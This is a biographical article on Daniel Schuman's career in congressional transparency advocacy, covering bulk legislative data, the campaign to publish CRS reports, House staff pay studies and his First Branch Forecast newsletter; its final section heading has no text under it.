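# Daniel Schuman: a career in congressional reform, from the Congressional Research Service to the American Governance Institute

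## Learning how Congress works: education and early jobs, 1999 to 2009

Daniel Schuman is an American lawyer and advocate who works on how the United States Congress runs itself, including how it publishes its bills and votes, what it pays its staff and what rules it sets for its proceedings. He first worked there as an intern in 2001. Since then he has spent about two years in the legislative branch (the House, the Senate and the agencies that serve them) and most of the rest of his career at nonprofits that press Congress to change. He now directs his own nonprofit, the American Governance Institute.

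Daniel Schuman is a familiar figure on Capitol Hill but little known outside Washington. The head of an international body devoted to open government had barely heard of him before they met in March 2026, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Those Who Keep Showing Up*, a warm profile prompted by the meeting. *Daniel Schuman wants Congress to have nice things (like transparency)*, a 2024 profile in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, calls him a fixture, and at times the only spectator, at meetings of the House panels that handle the chamber's administration and Congress's own budget. The biography he gave the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026 says near the top that he created the *First Branch Forecast*, a weekly newsletter about how Congress works, and EveryCRSReport.com, a website of congressional research reports, and co-founded an alliance called the Congressional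 Data Coalition. It also says he entered the FOIA (Freedom of Information Act) Hall of Fame in 2026.

The fullest record of Schuman's early career is a curriculum vitae that the U.S. House of Representatives published in 2013. Because he wrote it himself, it is good evidence of where and when he worked, but not of how much the work mattered.

| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 1999 – May 2001 | Georgia Trial Lawyers Association | Director of publications and public relations |
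| Sep – Oct 2001 | Office of Sen. Joseph Lieberman | Intern |
| Oct 2001 – Feb 2002 | Office of Rep. Rosa DeLauro | Intern |
| Feb – Nov 2002 (one record has 2003) | Office of Rep. Corrine Brown | Staff assistant |
| Sep 2006 – Jul 2007 | Congressional Research Service | Legislative attorney |
| Jul 2007 – Sep 2008 | American Constitution Society | Assistant director of communications |
| Sep 2008 – Mar 2009 | The Constitution Project | Director of communications and counsel |
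| Mar 2009 – May 2013 | Sunlight Foundation | Policy counsel |
| Jun 2013 – early 2015 (end uncertain) | Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) | Policy director |
| Early 2015 (start uncertain) – Oct 2023 | Demand Progress | Policy director |
| Oct 2023 – early 2024 (approximate) | POPVOX Foundation | Governance director |
| 2024, by July – present (start uncertain) | American Governance Institute | Founder and executive director |
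| Sep 2024 – Mar 2025 | Open Government Federal Advisory Committee | Chair, alongside the institute |

In his farewell post of May 20, 2013, the Sunlight Foundation's *Reflecting on Sunlight* (2013), Schuman wrote that he would join CREW, a government watchdog group, on June 3. The date he left CREW is less clear. Just Security's *Daniel Schuman*, an undated author page, lists Demand Progress, which campaigns on civil liberties and government reform, directly after CREW. Demand Progress Action's *Lobbying Registration* (2015) lists him as the group's lobbyist with effect from March 30, 2015. Ten weeks earlier he had signed a return covering 2014, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2015), probably on CREW's behalf. If so, he changed jobs between mid-January and the end of March 2015.

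After that, the newsletter is the best guide to when he changed jobs, because it moved with him. First Branch Forecast's *About* page lists Demand Progress's educational arm as publisher until October 2023 and the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works with Congress on technology, until early 2024. (The page says the POPVOX period began in "October 2013", an obvious typo.) According to Demand Progress, Sean Vitka became its policy director in October 2023, which supports that date. The newsletter reappeared at the American Governance Institute in the week of July 8, 2024, and ten days later the Data Foundation's *Daniel Schuman* (2024) listed him as the institute's executive director.

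### How Congress pays for itself, and who advises it

Congress decides its own budget. Each year it writes a set of spending bills for the whole federal government, and one of them, the Legislative Branch appropriations bill, covers the House, the Senate and their agencies. A subcommittee in each chamber drafts a version, usually after hearings where agency heads explain what they want. The bill sets funding amounts and becomes law once enacted. The committee report that goes with it contains instructions, such as to study a problem, publish information or submit a plan within ninety days. Most of these instructions lack the force of law, but offices usually follow them because the same subcommittee will decide their budget again the next year.

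Much of Schuman's later work involved that bill. Zach Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, told Roll Call that Schuman had specialized in using appropriations to change institutions step by step. According to the 2014 lobbying report, Schuman made two requests on the bill for fiscal year 2015. He asked for wording that would require bulk access to legislative data, so that anyone could download a whole collection of records at once, and for the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former advisory agency on science, which lost its funding in 1995. An instruction in a committee report can secure bulk access, but reviving the office requires money and a majority willing to spend it on Congress itself.

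The same bill pays for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), where Schuman later worked. CRS is a part of the Library of Congress that serves only Congress. Members and staffers can ask CRS whether a bill would survive a court challenge, for example, or how an existing programme works. An analyst or attorney answers in a conversation, a briefing or a memorandum. CRS staff do not take sides or recommend policies. They also keep these exchanges confidential, so a member can ask a basic question or try out a weak argument without opponents hearing of it. CRS also writes general reports for all of Congress. Congress opened these reports to the public in 2018, but a memorandum written for one office remains confidential unless that office releases it.

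Schuman arrived in a Congress that had cut its own staff and advisers six years before. Republicans won control of the House in November 1994 on a platform called the Contract with America, and Newt Gingrich became speaker. The platform included a promise to cut House committee staff by a third, as one of several reforms meant to restore public trust in government. Committee staff draft bills in detail and prepare hearings, and they tend to have known their subjects for longer than the members they serve. According to Roll Call, Gingrich sharply cut funding for committee staff and the support agencies while concentrating power in the leadership, and later speakers continued to concentrate it.

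"That stuff is why we don't have nice things," Schuman told the newspaper. He had set out the reasoning nine years earlier, in a speech on encryption published with Demand Progress' *#OpenGov National Action Plan Recommendations* (2015). He argued that Congress had lost much of its ability to understand complicated policy because it had halved House committee staff in three decades and cut its expert agencies "to the bone". Members therefore got their information from interested parties, above all the defence establishment, which keeps offices on Capitol Hill and places its people in members' offices.

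The mechanism is plausible, and people who study Congress now discuss it as "congressional capacity", meaning the staff, expertise, money, information and technology Congress has for making laws and overseeing the executive. But Schuman was an advocate speaking to a friendly audience, and he gave no source for the figure. His three decades, counted back from 2015, also include ten years before Gingrich became speaker. Schuman had not worked in Congress before the cuts, so his view of the 1990s is an interpretation of history, not a comparison from experience. It is hard to tell when he formed that view, but he held it by 2013, when his curriculum vitae listed "building legislative capacity" among his duties at the Sunlight Foundation.

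### Three congressional offices before law school

Schuman earned a bachelor's degree in political science and philosophy from Emory University in Atlanta in May 1999. That November he became director of publications and public relations at the Georgia Trial Lawyers Association, a professional group for lawyers who bring cases to court. He stayed for eighteen months and was managing editor of its law journal and website.

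He then moved to Washington, which the Open Government Partnership attributes to a long-standing interest in how big institutions work. In Roll Call, Schuman said he wanted to see "how the sausage was made". His first interview, for an internship with Joseph Lieberman, then a Democratic senator from Connecticut, was scheduled for September 11, 2001. That morning he took a city bus from his unfurnished apartment to Union Station and started walking to the Hart Senate Office Building. A crowd was running the other way, and officers with rifles stood around the grounds. The interview did not take place that day. He answered "And do what?" when asked long afterwards whether he had thought of giving up.

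He got the internship and, according to his curriculum vitae, started before the end of the month. It lasted until October. He then interned for Rosa DeLauro, a Democratic representative from the same state, and in February 2002 he took a paid job with Corrine Brown, a Democratic representative from Florida. He was a staff assistant, usually the most junior post in a member's office, with a lot of answering phones, handling mail and receiving visitors. He left in November.

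Two other sources give slightly different dates. The Open Government Partnership says he became a congressional staffer in 2001, which is correct only if his internship counts as a staff job. Demand Progress Action's lobbying registration form, which must list a lobbyist's earlier official posts, dates the job with Brown to 2003. The curriculum vitae is more reliable for the Brown job because it gives months, while the form gives only a year and a colleague signed it more than a decade later.

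Before law school, Schuman worked in Congress for fourteen months, in three offices across both chambers. He started at the front desk and only later became an attorney whom congressional staff consulted. His curriculum vitae lists titles and dates for those fourteen months but no bills, hearings or reforms, as one would expect for those jobs.

### Emory again, and ten months at CRS

He went back to Emory for a Juris Doctor and graduated cum laude in May 2006. He was a Ruth and Paul McLarty scholar, made the dean's list from autumn 2004 on, and won a Distinguished Service Award in his last year.

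According to his curriculum vitae, Schuman worked in his law school's clinic, where students handle real cases under a lawyer's supervision. In 2006 this work took him to the Georgia Supreme Court for arguments about the right to counsel, the constitutional guarantee that a person accused of a crime can have a lawyer. Few law students work on cases that reach a state's highest court. The curriculum vitae doesn't identify the case or give the result.

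It also lists four "clerkships", which were stints with legal employers rather than the year or two assisting a judge that the word usually means in American law. The employers were Fox Television Stations, the law firm Wiggins, Childs, Quinn & Pantazis, the Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group in Washington. Working for a broadcaster and two civil liberties organisations was reasonable preparation for his next job.

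In September 2006 Schuman joined CRS as a legislative attorney, specialising in communications and telecommunications, national security and civil liberties, and religion. He briefed congressional staff and wrote confidential reports. He left in July 2007.

His later biographies nearly always mention his ten months at CRS, which give an outside critic of Congress the standing of a former insider. Because confidential reports leave no public record, outsiders can't check what Schuman advised, whether the advice was good, or whether any member acted on it. He had earlier been a junior member of the staff whose questions CRS answers, and now he was writing the answers. He learned first-hand which documents CRS produced and who was allowed to see them, an issue he would spend years on in his next career.

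### Two constitutional groups and the move to Sunlight

After CRS, he became assistant director of communications at the American Constitution Society, described in his curriculum vitae as a nonpartisan progressive organisation promoting the Constitution's fundamental values. He wrote for and edited ACSBlog, dealt with the press, and oversaw the launch of ACS ResearchLink, a tool that connected advocates who needed legal research with academics who could do it.

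In September 2008 he became director of communications and counsel at the Constitution Project, a bipartisan think tank concerned with constitutional safeguards, where he stayed for six months. Two of the publications he says he oversaw there relate to his other interests: a report on the right to counsel, the subject of his clinic work in Georgia, and a *Congressional Oversight Manual*, on Congress's supervision of the executive. Overseeing them in a communications job doesn't necessarily mean he wrote them.

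Before March 2009, Schuman had spent about 38 months in communications jobs, where he edited, ran websites and dealt with reporters, and about 24 months in the legislative branch. He had practised law less than one would expect from his degree.

Schuman joined the Sunlight Foundation that month as policy counsel, where both halves of that experience were useful. The foundation was a young nonprofit that used technology to open up government, and in his farewell post four years later he recalled it as a technology group "with a policy sideline". He was the second person on its policy team, which at the time worked on the transparency of the legislative branch.

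## Opening Congress's information to the public

When Schuman joined Sunlight, the official place to follow a bill was THOMAS, a website that the Library of Congress had launched in 1995. It showed each bill on a page made for people to read, but according to the Open Government Partnership, links to those pages broke so often that people could not share them. THOMAS also had no bulk download and no application programming interface, which would have let other programs retrieve specific information. Developers therefore had to write "scrapers", programs that open pages one by one and copy the text into a database.

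In *Sunlight Testimony On Bulk Access To THOMAS Before House*, Schuman (2012) told Congress's funding subcommittee that scrapers were slow and often broke. People still depended on them. GovTrack.us, a free bill-tracking site founded by the developer Joshua Tauberer, ran on scraped data. Sunlight also had an interest, since more than 400,000 people had downloaded its Congress app.

### One bill, as a page and as a record

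One example is H.R. 5882, the House's Legislative Branch spending bill for fiscal year 2013. Ander Crenshaw, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, reported it to the House on June 1, 2012. THOMAS showed that step in a dated list on the bill's status page. People can read such a list easily, but a scraper must use the page's layout to separate the date from the description of the action. If the Library rearranges the page, the scraper fails or, worse, copies the wrong text.

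A structured record of the same bill uses XML, a format that puts a label around each piece of information. Every bill has the same labelled fields for its number, its sponsor, and each step and its date. A journalist can load a whole Congress's bills into a spreadsheet and list those that left committee but never got a vote, or count how many days each one waited. A developer can write a program that sends an alert whenever a new step appears. The Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes federal documents, now updates the files for the current Congress every four hours.

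GPO and the Library of Congress (2020) did not release status data for 2003 to 2012, including the record for H.R. 5882, until December 2020, eight years after the bill.

### The task force he argued against

At Sunlight, Schuman wrote and testified about this problem for years. He also directed the Advisory Committee on Transparency, a Sunlight project rather than a government body. It brought together groups from the left and right to support the Congressional Transparency Caucus, whose members wanted to educate policymakers about openness. He still listed the post in a 2022 biography on Congress's website.

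In his February 2012 comments, Schuman complained mainly of delay. Congress had told the Library and GPO in 2009 to study bulk downloads, and three years later they had produced no report. He asked appropriators to require bulk access within 120 days and to set up an advisory committee of agency staff and members of the public. Others also called for similar measures. The Congressional Data Coalition's *General Resources*, a history of the campaign, lists a 2007 report by transparency groups that asked for structured data and a 2010 bill by Representative Bill Foster that included an advisory committee. In April 2012, thirty organisations and companies made the same two requests as Schuman.

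The House Appropriations Committee was more cautious. In its report on H.R. 5882, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2013* (2012), the committee said it shared the groups' goals but worried about authenticity. GPO digitally signs its PDF files so that readers can check that nobody has altered them, and the committee believed that no comparable method existed for XML. It also asked what bulk data would cost, and whether Congress might have to confirm or refute outsiders' analyses of it. It directed staff from the Library, CRS, GPO, the Clerk of the House and other offices to form a task force to study these questions.

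Two days before the committee filed its report, Schuman and Mill (2012), in *Appropriators May Undercut Legislative Transparency*, called the task force proposed in the draft "another recipe for delay". It had no outside members and no deadline, and they read the draft as banning new bulk downloads until the task force reported. They also thought the worry about authenticity was misplaced. GPO already issued a separate file with its XML documents that let users verify them, and nearly a million people a month relied on unauthenticated THOMAS pages. The final passage on the task force still provides for no outside members and sets no deadline, but it contains no ban on new bulk downloads.

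Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, tried to require bulk access through an amendment. The Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may consider, blocked it, as the Sunlight Foundation's *Issa amendment denied, but leadership supports bulk access* (2012) reported. The same day, June 6, Issa joined Speaker John Boehner, Majority Leader Eric Cantor and Crenshaw in a statement promising bulk access "without further delay" and relying on the task force to deliver it. The Sunlight Foundation, Schuman's employer, welcomed the promise in *Major Transparency Milestone in Bulk Access Statement* (2012), a week after Schuman's criticism.

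His prediction of delay was wrong. The task force reported on December 31, 2012, and recommended that agencies make XML and bulk access a priority. Ten days later GPO (2013) released the text of House bills in bulk. Boehner and Cantor presented the release as a priority of House leaders, while Steny Hoyer, the second-ranking Democrat, credited GPO and the Clerk, according to Roll Call's *House Bill Batches to Be Made Available Free to Public* (2013). By February 2013 the House had held two public meetings on bulk data, so the process had begun to resemble the advisory committee Schuman had asked for a year earlier. He and other outsiders can fairly claim to have kept the request before Congress, and the committee mentioned their requests in explaining its decision. But House appropriators designed the task force over his objections.

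### What he asked for in 2013

On March 13, 2013, Schuman testified before Issa's committee (Schuman 2013). The hearing and nearly all of his requests concerned the executive branch. He wanted quick action on four bills, including the DATA Act, which was meant to let the public follow federal money from the president's budget to the final recipient. Another bill would put the reports that agencies must send to Congress on a single website. He also asked for rules on releasing the Justice Department's legal opinions, because Sunlight had found that the department was withholding 39 per cent of the 509 it had issued since 1998.

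Schuman's only request about Congress in the main text was that the committee post CRS reports on its own subjects. He mentioned bulk legislative data only in a footnote, joking that he couldn't help bringing it up. He argued for it more fully on March 29, when he sent House appropriators comments reminding them of the leaders' promise (Schuman, 2013).

### The Congressional Data Coalition

The task force came before the Congressional Data Coalition, although the Open Government Partnership's profile says that Schuman and his colleagues organised the coalition first and then won the task force through its advocacy. In *Public Access to Legislative Information*, Tauberer and Schuman (2014) date the coalition to 2014 and ask Congress to "continue to support" the task force, which had reported in 2012. The profile may have confused the coalition with the looser group of thirty that wrote to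 appropriators in April 2012, before the task force was formed.

By then Schuman was at CREW, where he directed the coalition. Eighteen organisations and individuals backed the March 2014 testimony, including Sunlight, Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. The coalition now has about thirty members, including Americans for Tax Reform on the right, Common Cause on the left, the American Library Association, and companies such as Quorum and Fastcase, which have a commercial interest in good data. Schuman is its chairman and one of its two contacts. The other, Zach Graves, worked at R Street when he and Schuman built the coalition's website.

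In the testimony, Tauberer and Schuman asked appropriators to keep supporting the task force and to direct the Library and GPO to publish bill status as structured data within ninety days of the spending bill becoming law. They adapted wording for the second request from Issa's failed amendment. Bill status was the main gap because, as they pointed out, no office in Congress could supply a spreadsheet of every bill introduced since January 2013. It was also urgent because the Library planned to retire THOMAS at the end of 2014, which would break tools that scraped it.

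| Information released in bulk | Date | Timing against the March 2014 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Text of House bills | January 2013 | Fourteen months before |
| Summaries of House bills | February 2014 | One month before |
| Text of Senate bills | January 2015 | Ten months after |
| Status of House and Senate bills from 2013 on | February 2016 | Nearly two years after |
| Status of bills from 2003 to 2012 | December 2020 | Almost seven years after |

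The coalition can't claim credit for the first two releases, although its members had been asking for legislative data for years. Its strongest claim is to the release of bill status data. Six weeks after the testimony, House appropriators asked the Library, GPO and the Clerk to publish that data by the start of the next Congress, in January 2015. The agencies published it about thirteen months late. GPO's press release, reprinted in Free Government Information's *Announcement* (2016), attributes the project to the direction of the House Appropriations Committee and does not mention the coalition.

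When the agencies confirmed their plans, Schuman gave much of the credit to House leaders of both parties and to staff, in the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congress Poised for Leap to Open Up Legislative Data*. Tauberer could also claim some credit. He had petitioned appropriators separately in 2012 and 2013, and he ran GovTrack, one of the services that used the data. Tauberer (2018), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, said that GovTrack had nine million American visitors in a year.

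### From publishing data to mapping it

The task force had finished its original job once bill status was published, as a House committee on modernising Congress noted in 2020. The committee still recommended making the task force permanent because its quarterly public meetings had proved useful to the Clerk's office and to outside groups. The task force became the Congressional Data Task Force in June 2022, according to GPO.

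The meetings also keep work going between Congressional Hackathons, events at the Capitol where congressional staff and outside technologists identify practical problems and propose fixes. Hoyer and Cantor organised the first in 2011, and its participants put bulk legislative data on their to-do list. The Open Government Partnership credits the series with a central House calendar, digital signatures on the forms constituents submit when they ask a member's office for help, and better access for disabled people to more than 500 House websites. It doesn't say that Schuman had a role in any of these.

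Schuman has a closer connection to the "data map", a catalogue of the data that Congress and its agencies hold, from committee records to budget analyses. Appropriators had requested it, and the House Digital Service (an in-house technology team) and the Congressional Data Coalition presented a first version at the seventh Hackathon in 2025. Each entry describes where a dataset comes from, what format it is in and who may use it. By December 2025 the map covered more than 130 datasets, and a public search page was in development.

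Those figures come from Hart (2026), the head of the Data Foundation, who asked appropriators to pay for the map. He called it a prototype built by "motivated supporters" and warned that volunteers could not replace a funded institution. The same month, Schuman requested staff for the task force itself.

### The fight over CRS reports

Schuman's other campaign was for public access to finished documents, the general reports that CRS kept on an internal website open to Congress's 20,000 or so staff. For decades, CRS resisted giving the public the same access. In the Congressional Data Coalition's *Why I Came To Believe CRS Reports Should be Publicly Available* (2016), Schuman recalls leaving his first congressional job with an armful of reports, and later working at CRS without really questioning its policy. He changed his mind while working at nonprofits, where he saw that lobbyists could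 buy the reports from private vendors and former staffers could get them from friends, while most other people didn't know they existed.

CRS set out its case against publishing its reports in *Congressional Policy Concerning the Distribution of CRS Written Products to the Public* (1999). Since the 1950s, Congress had barred CRS by law from publishing without a committee's approval. CRS argued that publication would bring calls from the public and pressure from lobbyists, and would tempt analysts to write for academic peers instead of legislators. Members might also make more confidential requests to avoid early publicity, which would leave analysts less time for general reports. Publication also risked copyright claims, because some reports reproduce other people's material.

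Its most technical argument concerned the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members and their aides from having to answer in court for legislative work. The Supreme Court had ruled that the clause does not cover informing the public. If CRS became known for informing the public, judges might stop treating it as an extension of congressional staff, and people suing over a report might obtain CRS's confidential files.

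Much of the case against publication was weak by 2016. Congressional committees had been publishing CRS reports since the 1970s, and R Street pointed out that no court had forced an analyst to testify as a result. Stanley Brand, a former general counsel to the House, had told Senator John McCain in 1998 that he saw no "realistic threat" to analysts or their files. The bills Schuman supported also stated that publication would not affect the constitutional privilege. Congress could limit calls from the public by removing analysts' contact details and having GPO host the site.

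The argument about CRS's culture is harder to dismiss. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, then the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, said in 2016 that Congress depended on CRS for "quick and dirty analysis that is sometimes not perfect", and she feared publication would slow it down. Schuman replied that CRS had already grown timid in the 1990s, out of fear of Congress. Government Executive's *Long-Proprietary Congressional Research Reports Will Now Be Made Public* (2018) offers him some support. It reported that in January 2018, before any official public site existed, current and former analysts complained to CRS's director that the agency was avoiding conclusions. CRS had therefore become cautious despite the secrecy, though this doesn't show that publication would make it bolder. In testimony for the fiscal 2024 budget, Schuman called CRS's old concerns "moot" but did not compare reports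 from before and after the change.

### EveryCRSReport.com and the law of 2018

On October 19, 2016, Schuman and his allies published the reports themselves on EveryCRSReport.com. The site launched with 8,200 reports, all those then on CRS's internal site. Schuman (2016) explained in *Announcing* that one Democratic and one Republican member of Congress supplied the files through an automatic feed. The site removed nearly all analysts' names and contact details and added a note on copyright, showing in practice how CRS's objections could be met.

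The Sunlight Foundation, Schuman's former employer, called the site his "brainchild" in *EveryCRSReport.com makes taxpayer-funded research freely available to the public* (2016), but others did much of the work. According to the site's *About* page, Tauberer built and maintained it, Graves co-founded the coalition that created it, and Demand Progress's educational arm funded it. The site would not have been complete without the two members of Congress who supplied the reports.

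In March 2018, Congress required the Library to put CRS's non-confidential reports online, through a provision in a 2,232-page spending bill. Representatives Mike Quigley and Leonard Lance and Senators Patrick Leahy and McCain, two from each party, had sponsored the legislation behind it. The best outside evidence of Schuman's role comes from the Federation of American Scientists (2018), where Steven Aftergood had been posting leaked and shared reports for years. It said Schuman "led the most recent campaign" in an effort more than two decades old. It also noted that most of the reports were already online by then, so the law achieved less than it would have earlier. R Street also claimed a leading role, and its vice president Kevin Kosar, like Schuman, had worked at CRS.

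The Library opened its site on September 18, 2018, with 628 reports, all as PDFs. "We've crossed the Rubicon," Schuman told The Washington Times (2018), but he estimated that the Library was publishing only a fifth to a tenth of what the law required. He also called the site's $1.5 million cost "unreasonably expensive" (Chappellet-Lanier, 2018, *Library of Congress launches awaited public-facing CRS reports website*). By the time of his fiscal 2024 testimony, the official collection had grown to nearly 11,000 reports, while his own site, EveryCRSReport.com, had more than 20,000. By April 2026 his site had 23,117, including about 5,100 from a University of North Texas archive.

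Much of what CRS has yet to publish is historical. It holds some 30,000 reports in an internal archive and disputes that the 2018 law lets it publish those that were no longer current. Schuman says CRS estimated that converting them would cost $2.4 million, which he considered far too high. Readers have kept using his site, which had about 50,000 hits a month when the official one opened. According to his 2022 biography, it had more than 400,000 unique visitors a month, though this is the organisation's own count and measures visitors rather than hits.

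## Strengthening Congress through budgets, rules and a newsletter

The law that opened CRS reports to the public passed in March 2018 as part of a spending bill. A month later, Schuman returned to the House subcommittee that funds Congress, this time with a request about congressional staff.

He had been policy director at Demand Progress for about three years. A biography he gave the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2019 describes the group as progressive and grassroots, with 2.5 million members. He led its work on Congress, surveillance and money in politics.

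His method for changing Congress hardly varied. He looked for a fault small enough for one committee or office to fix, such as a missing study or a file in an unusable format. He then drafted a remedy that Congress could adopt with little rewriting, usually an instruction for a committee report or a change to the House rules. He also looked for allies, preferably some from the right. He took appropriations requests to the Legislative Branch subcommittees in spring and sent proposed rules to the House before each new Congress. Afterwards he published a list of what Congress had accepted and left out, and asked again for the rest.

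### From a staff study to a higher pay ceiling

In 2010, while at the Sunlight Foundation, Schuman found that average salaries for most Washington-based jobs in House members' offices had fallen significantly over 25 years, after adjusting for inflation. He cited this finding in his April 2018 testimony, which Alex Howard of the Sunlight Foundation and Jason Briefel of the Senior Executives Association joined. He also noted that the House had studied its own workforce 17 times in four decades, but not since 2010.

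Schuman asked the House to resume its studies, look for pay gaps with the executive branch and between staff of different genders and races, and publish the totals without identifying anyone. He did not ask for a raise, and the request was easy to grant because a study costs little and doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

The House Appropriations Committee responded on May 21 in *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2019* (2018). Under the heading "Study on House Salaries", it told the House's chief administrative officer to hire an outside firm within a year of the bill becoming law. The firm was to compare House pay with pay in the executive branch and the private sector, and to check whether men and women, and people of different ethnic groups, earned similar pay for similar work. The report doesn't name Schuman, but the instruction closely follows his testimony, except that it omits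 his request for publication and doesn't mention how long staff stay.

Schuman live-tweeted the committee's meeting on the bill. After the House passed it in June, the Congressional Data Coalition's *House passes the best leg branch approps bill in 8 years* listed what the bill contained, what it lacked and what Demand Progress wanted from the Senate, beginning with a matching pay study. According to the LegBranch.org article *What's in the FY2019 House Legislative Branch Appropriation?*, the two chambers agreed in September to order a Senate pay study, but negotiators removed the comparisons by race, ethnicity and gender.

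The House study went ahead in July 2019. The consulting firm ICF surveyed all 10,356 House staff, and 51 per cent answered. The *2019 House of Representatives Compensation and Diversity Study Report* put the average salary in members' offices at $56,340 and compared some jobs with similar ones elsewhere.

| Job in a member's office | House average, 2010 | House average, 2019 | Federal government average | Private sector average |
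|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff or deputy | $136,588 | $135,703 | $150,610 | $169,755 |
| Legislative director or deputy | $89,674 | $84,929 | $128,650 | $116,610 |
| Counsel | Not given | $69,031 | $140,800 | $153,260 |

Legislative directors, who run a member's policy work, earned about 5 per cent less than in 2010, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparisons with other employers are rougher because ICF matched job types without adjusting for experience. Counsel in members' offices had held their posts for a year and a half on average, which may explain part of their very large pay gap.

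Schuman was meanwhile asking for more money for Congress as a whole. In March 2019 Graves, Schuman and colleagues (2019), in *Letter on FY2020 302b Allocation for the Legislative Branch*, urged House appropriators to give the legislative branch a larger share of the year's spending. Its funds had fallen by 7 per cent in a decade, after inflation, while the total available to appropriators had grown by 10 per cent. The signatories, whom POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Congress to Increase Funding for the Legislative Branch* lists in full, ranged from FreedomWorks on the right to Progressive Democrats of America on the left and included ten former members of Congress. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

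Others also argued for more support for congressional staff. Goldman (2019), the president of Democracy Fund Voice, told the House subcommittee in April to put staff pay first. In written testimony for the R Street Institute, Burgat (2019) argued for more staff resources.

The House's limit on what any employee may earn was a separate problem. In practice, members' own pay holds that limit down, and members had gone more than ten years without a raise. In June 2019, a dispute over whether to give them one held up the Legislative Branch bill, The Hill reported in *House approves bill increasing federal worker pay*.

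Congress finally raised the ceiling on staff pay in the fiscal 2020 spending package, which became law on December 20, 2019. Kiko (2020), in *ICYMI*, a notice from the House's chief administrative officer, told offices they could pay up to $173,900 from January 1. The old limit was apparently $168,411, the highest salary any chief of staff or legislative director reported in the 2019 survey, which would make the increase about 3 per cent. Offices got no extra money for raises. Few people stood to gain at first, since three-quarters of chiefs of staff earned $160,000 or less.

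Roll Call counts the higher ceiling among Schuman's successes. The documents support his part in the study well, but not his part in raising the ceiling. His 2018 testimony doesn't mention a ceiling, and neither did his newsletter when it covered the package three days after it became law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2020), neither chamber's committee had put the increase in its version of the bill, and it appeared only in the final law. Negotiators must therefore have added it late, and the public documents don't show who asked them to.

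The study may have helped by giving negotiators fresh evidence of low pay. They also had another reason to act, because the quarrel over members' salaries had left senior staff pay stuck. Schuman helped build the case for paying staff better, but crediting him with the higher ceiling is an inference.

### House rules and the whistleblower office

Every two years a newly elected House adopts its rules, which cover matters ranging from committee names to how long members have to read a bill. It doesn't need approval from the Senate or the president. Drafting happens in the months around the election, so Demand Progress published its proposals early, in September 2018 for the Congress that began in 2019 and in August 2020 for the next one.

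The 2020 report contained 129 recommendations, which Demand Progress conceded might overwhelm readers. A few weeks later, its *Select Recommendations for Updating the House Rules 117th Congress* (2020) cut the list to 13. The group chose them partly by how feasible they were, how much they would strengthen the House and whether they could win political support. For the Congress that began in 2023, Demand Progress (2022) worked with the Lincoln Network, where Zach Graves had been head of policy, on a list of ten priorities that included a permanent subcommittee on modernising Congress, a chief data officer for the House and a more regular calendar.

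Schuman's team also checked whether the House carried out the rules it adopted. First Branch Forecast's *Reforms Included in the House Rules for the 116th Congress* (2020) gives the status of each reform from 2019. It records, for example, that a new committee on modernising Congress started late, in March, but had issued 45 recommendations.

One of those 2019 rules created the Office of the Whistleblower Ombudsman, which trains House offices to receive information from whistleblowers safely. Demand Progress says in a biography of Schuman that he was "instrumental" in creating it, and Roll Call says he successfully lobbied for it. Earlier documents give more credit to others. At the April 2018 hearing where Schuman asked for the pay study, Samantha Feinstein of the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, asked for a whistleblower centre. The committee ordered a study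 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Congressional Data Coalition reported this in June and supported a permanent office, but referred readers to the Government Accountability Project's testimony for details.

After the House adopted the rule, POGO's *House of Representatives Adopts Whistleblower and Ethics Reforms for Itself* credited Representative Jackie Speier with leading the effort and said the Make It Safe Coalition had also pushed for it. POGO helped steer that coalition, so it had an interest in who got the credit. The 2020 announcement from Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Names Shanna Devine First Director of Whistleblower Ombudsman Office*, quotes three outside groups, but not Demand Progress. Schuman supported the office and probably helped get it into the rules, but the whistleblower groups have a better claim to the idea.

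The House made the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds permanent in 2021. According to its *2025 Whistleblower Ombuds Annual Report*, 57 per cent of House offices took part in its training in 2025 and 28 per cent consulted it about a case.

### The First Branch Forecast

Schuman supports every stage of this work through the newsletter, where he tells staff and reporters when a committee will meet, what its bill contains and what he thinks is wrong with it.

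First Branch Forecast's *Forecast for December 23, 2019* (2019) is a typical issue from the Demand Progress years. It covers the House's impeachment of Donald Trump that week. Its section on spending opens with a printing problem that had delayed the bills, then gives the vote totals and the final figure for the legislative branch, $5.049 billion. Shorter items cover ethics cases, freedom-of-information lawsuits, new guidance on mail to constituents and a plan to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, and the issue ends with a calendar.

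The writers openly favor more money for the legislative branch, calling its increase a "pittance" and saying how much they had wanted instead. Their figures are still reliable. They put the increase at 4.4 per cent, while the Congressional Research Service (CRS) puts it at 4.2, because CRS counted $10 million in extra money for GAO in the previous year's total.

Jean Parvin Bordewich, a former staff director of the Senate Rules Committee, told Roll Call that the newsletter was the first thing she read every Monday. She was not a disinterested reader, because she had also worked for the Hewlett Foundation, which funded projects at Demand Progress while Schuman worked at Demand Progress. By its publisher's count, the newsletter gained more than 1,000 subscribers in 2025 and had more than 3,000 weekly readers by the end of that year. The House alone has more than 10,000 staff, so this is a specialist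 readership, but it is useful to someone trying to influence the offices that run Congress.

According to its own history, the newsletter began in 2018. Schuman's biographies fit that date, since the one attached to his April 2018 testimony doesn't mention a newsletter and the one from March 2019 does. Roll Call wrote in July 2024 that he had published it for "nearly a decade", probably because it rounded up or counted earlier emails under another name.

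The newsletter and the team that wrote it moved to the POPVOX Foundation together. The First Branch Forecast called the move "a natural progression" from nearly 15 years of shared projects with Marci Harris, the foundation's chief executive, whom Schuman had met when she was a congressional staffer. The arrangement lasted only a few months.

### The American Governance Institute

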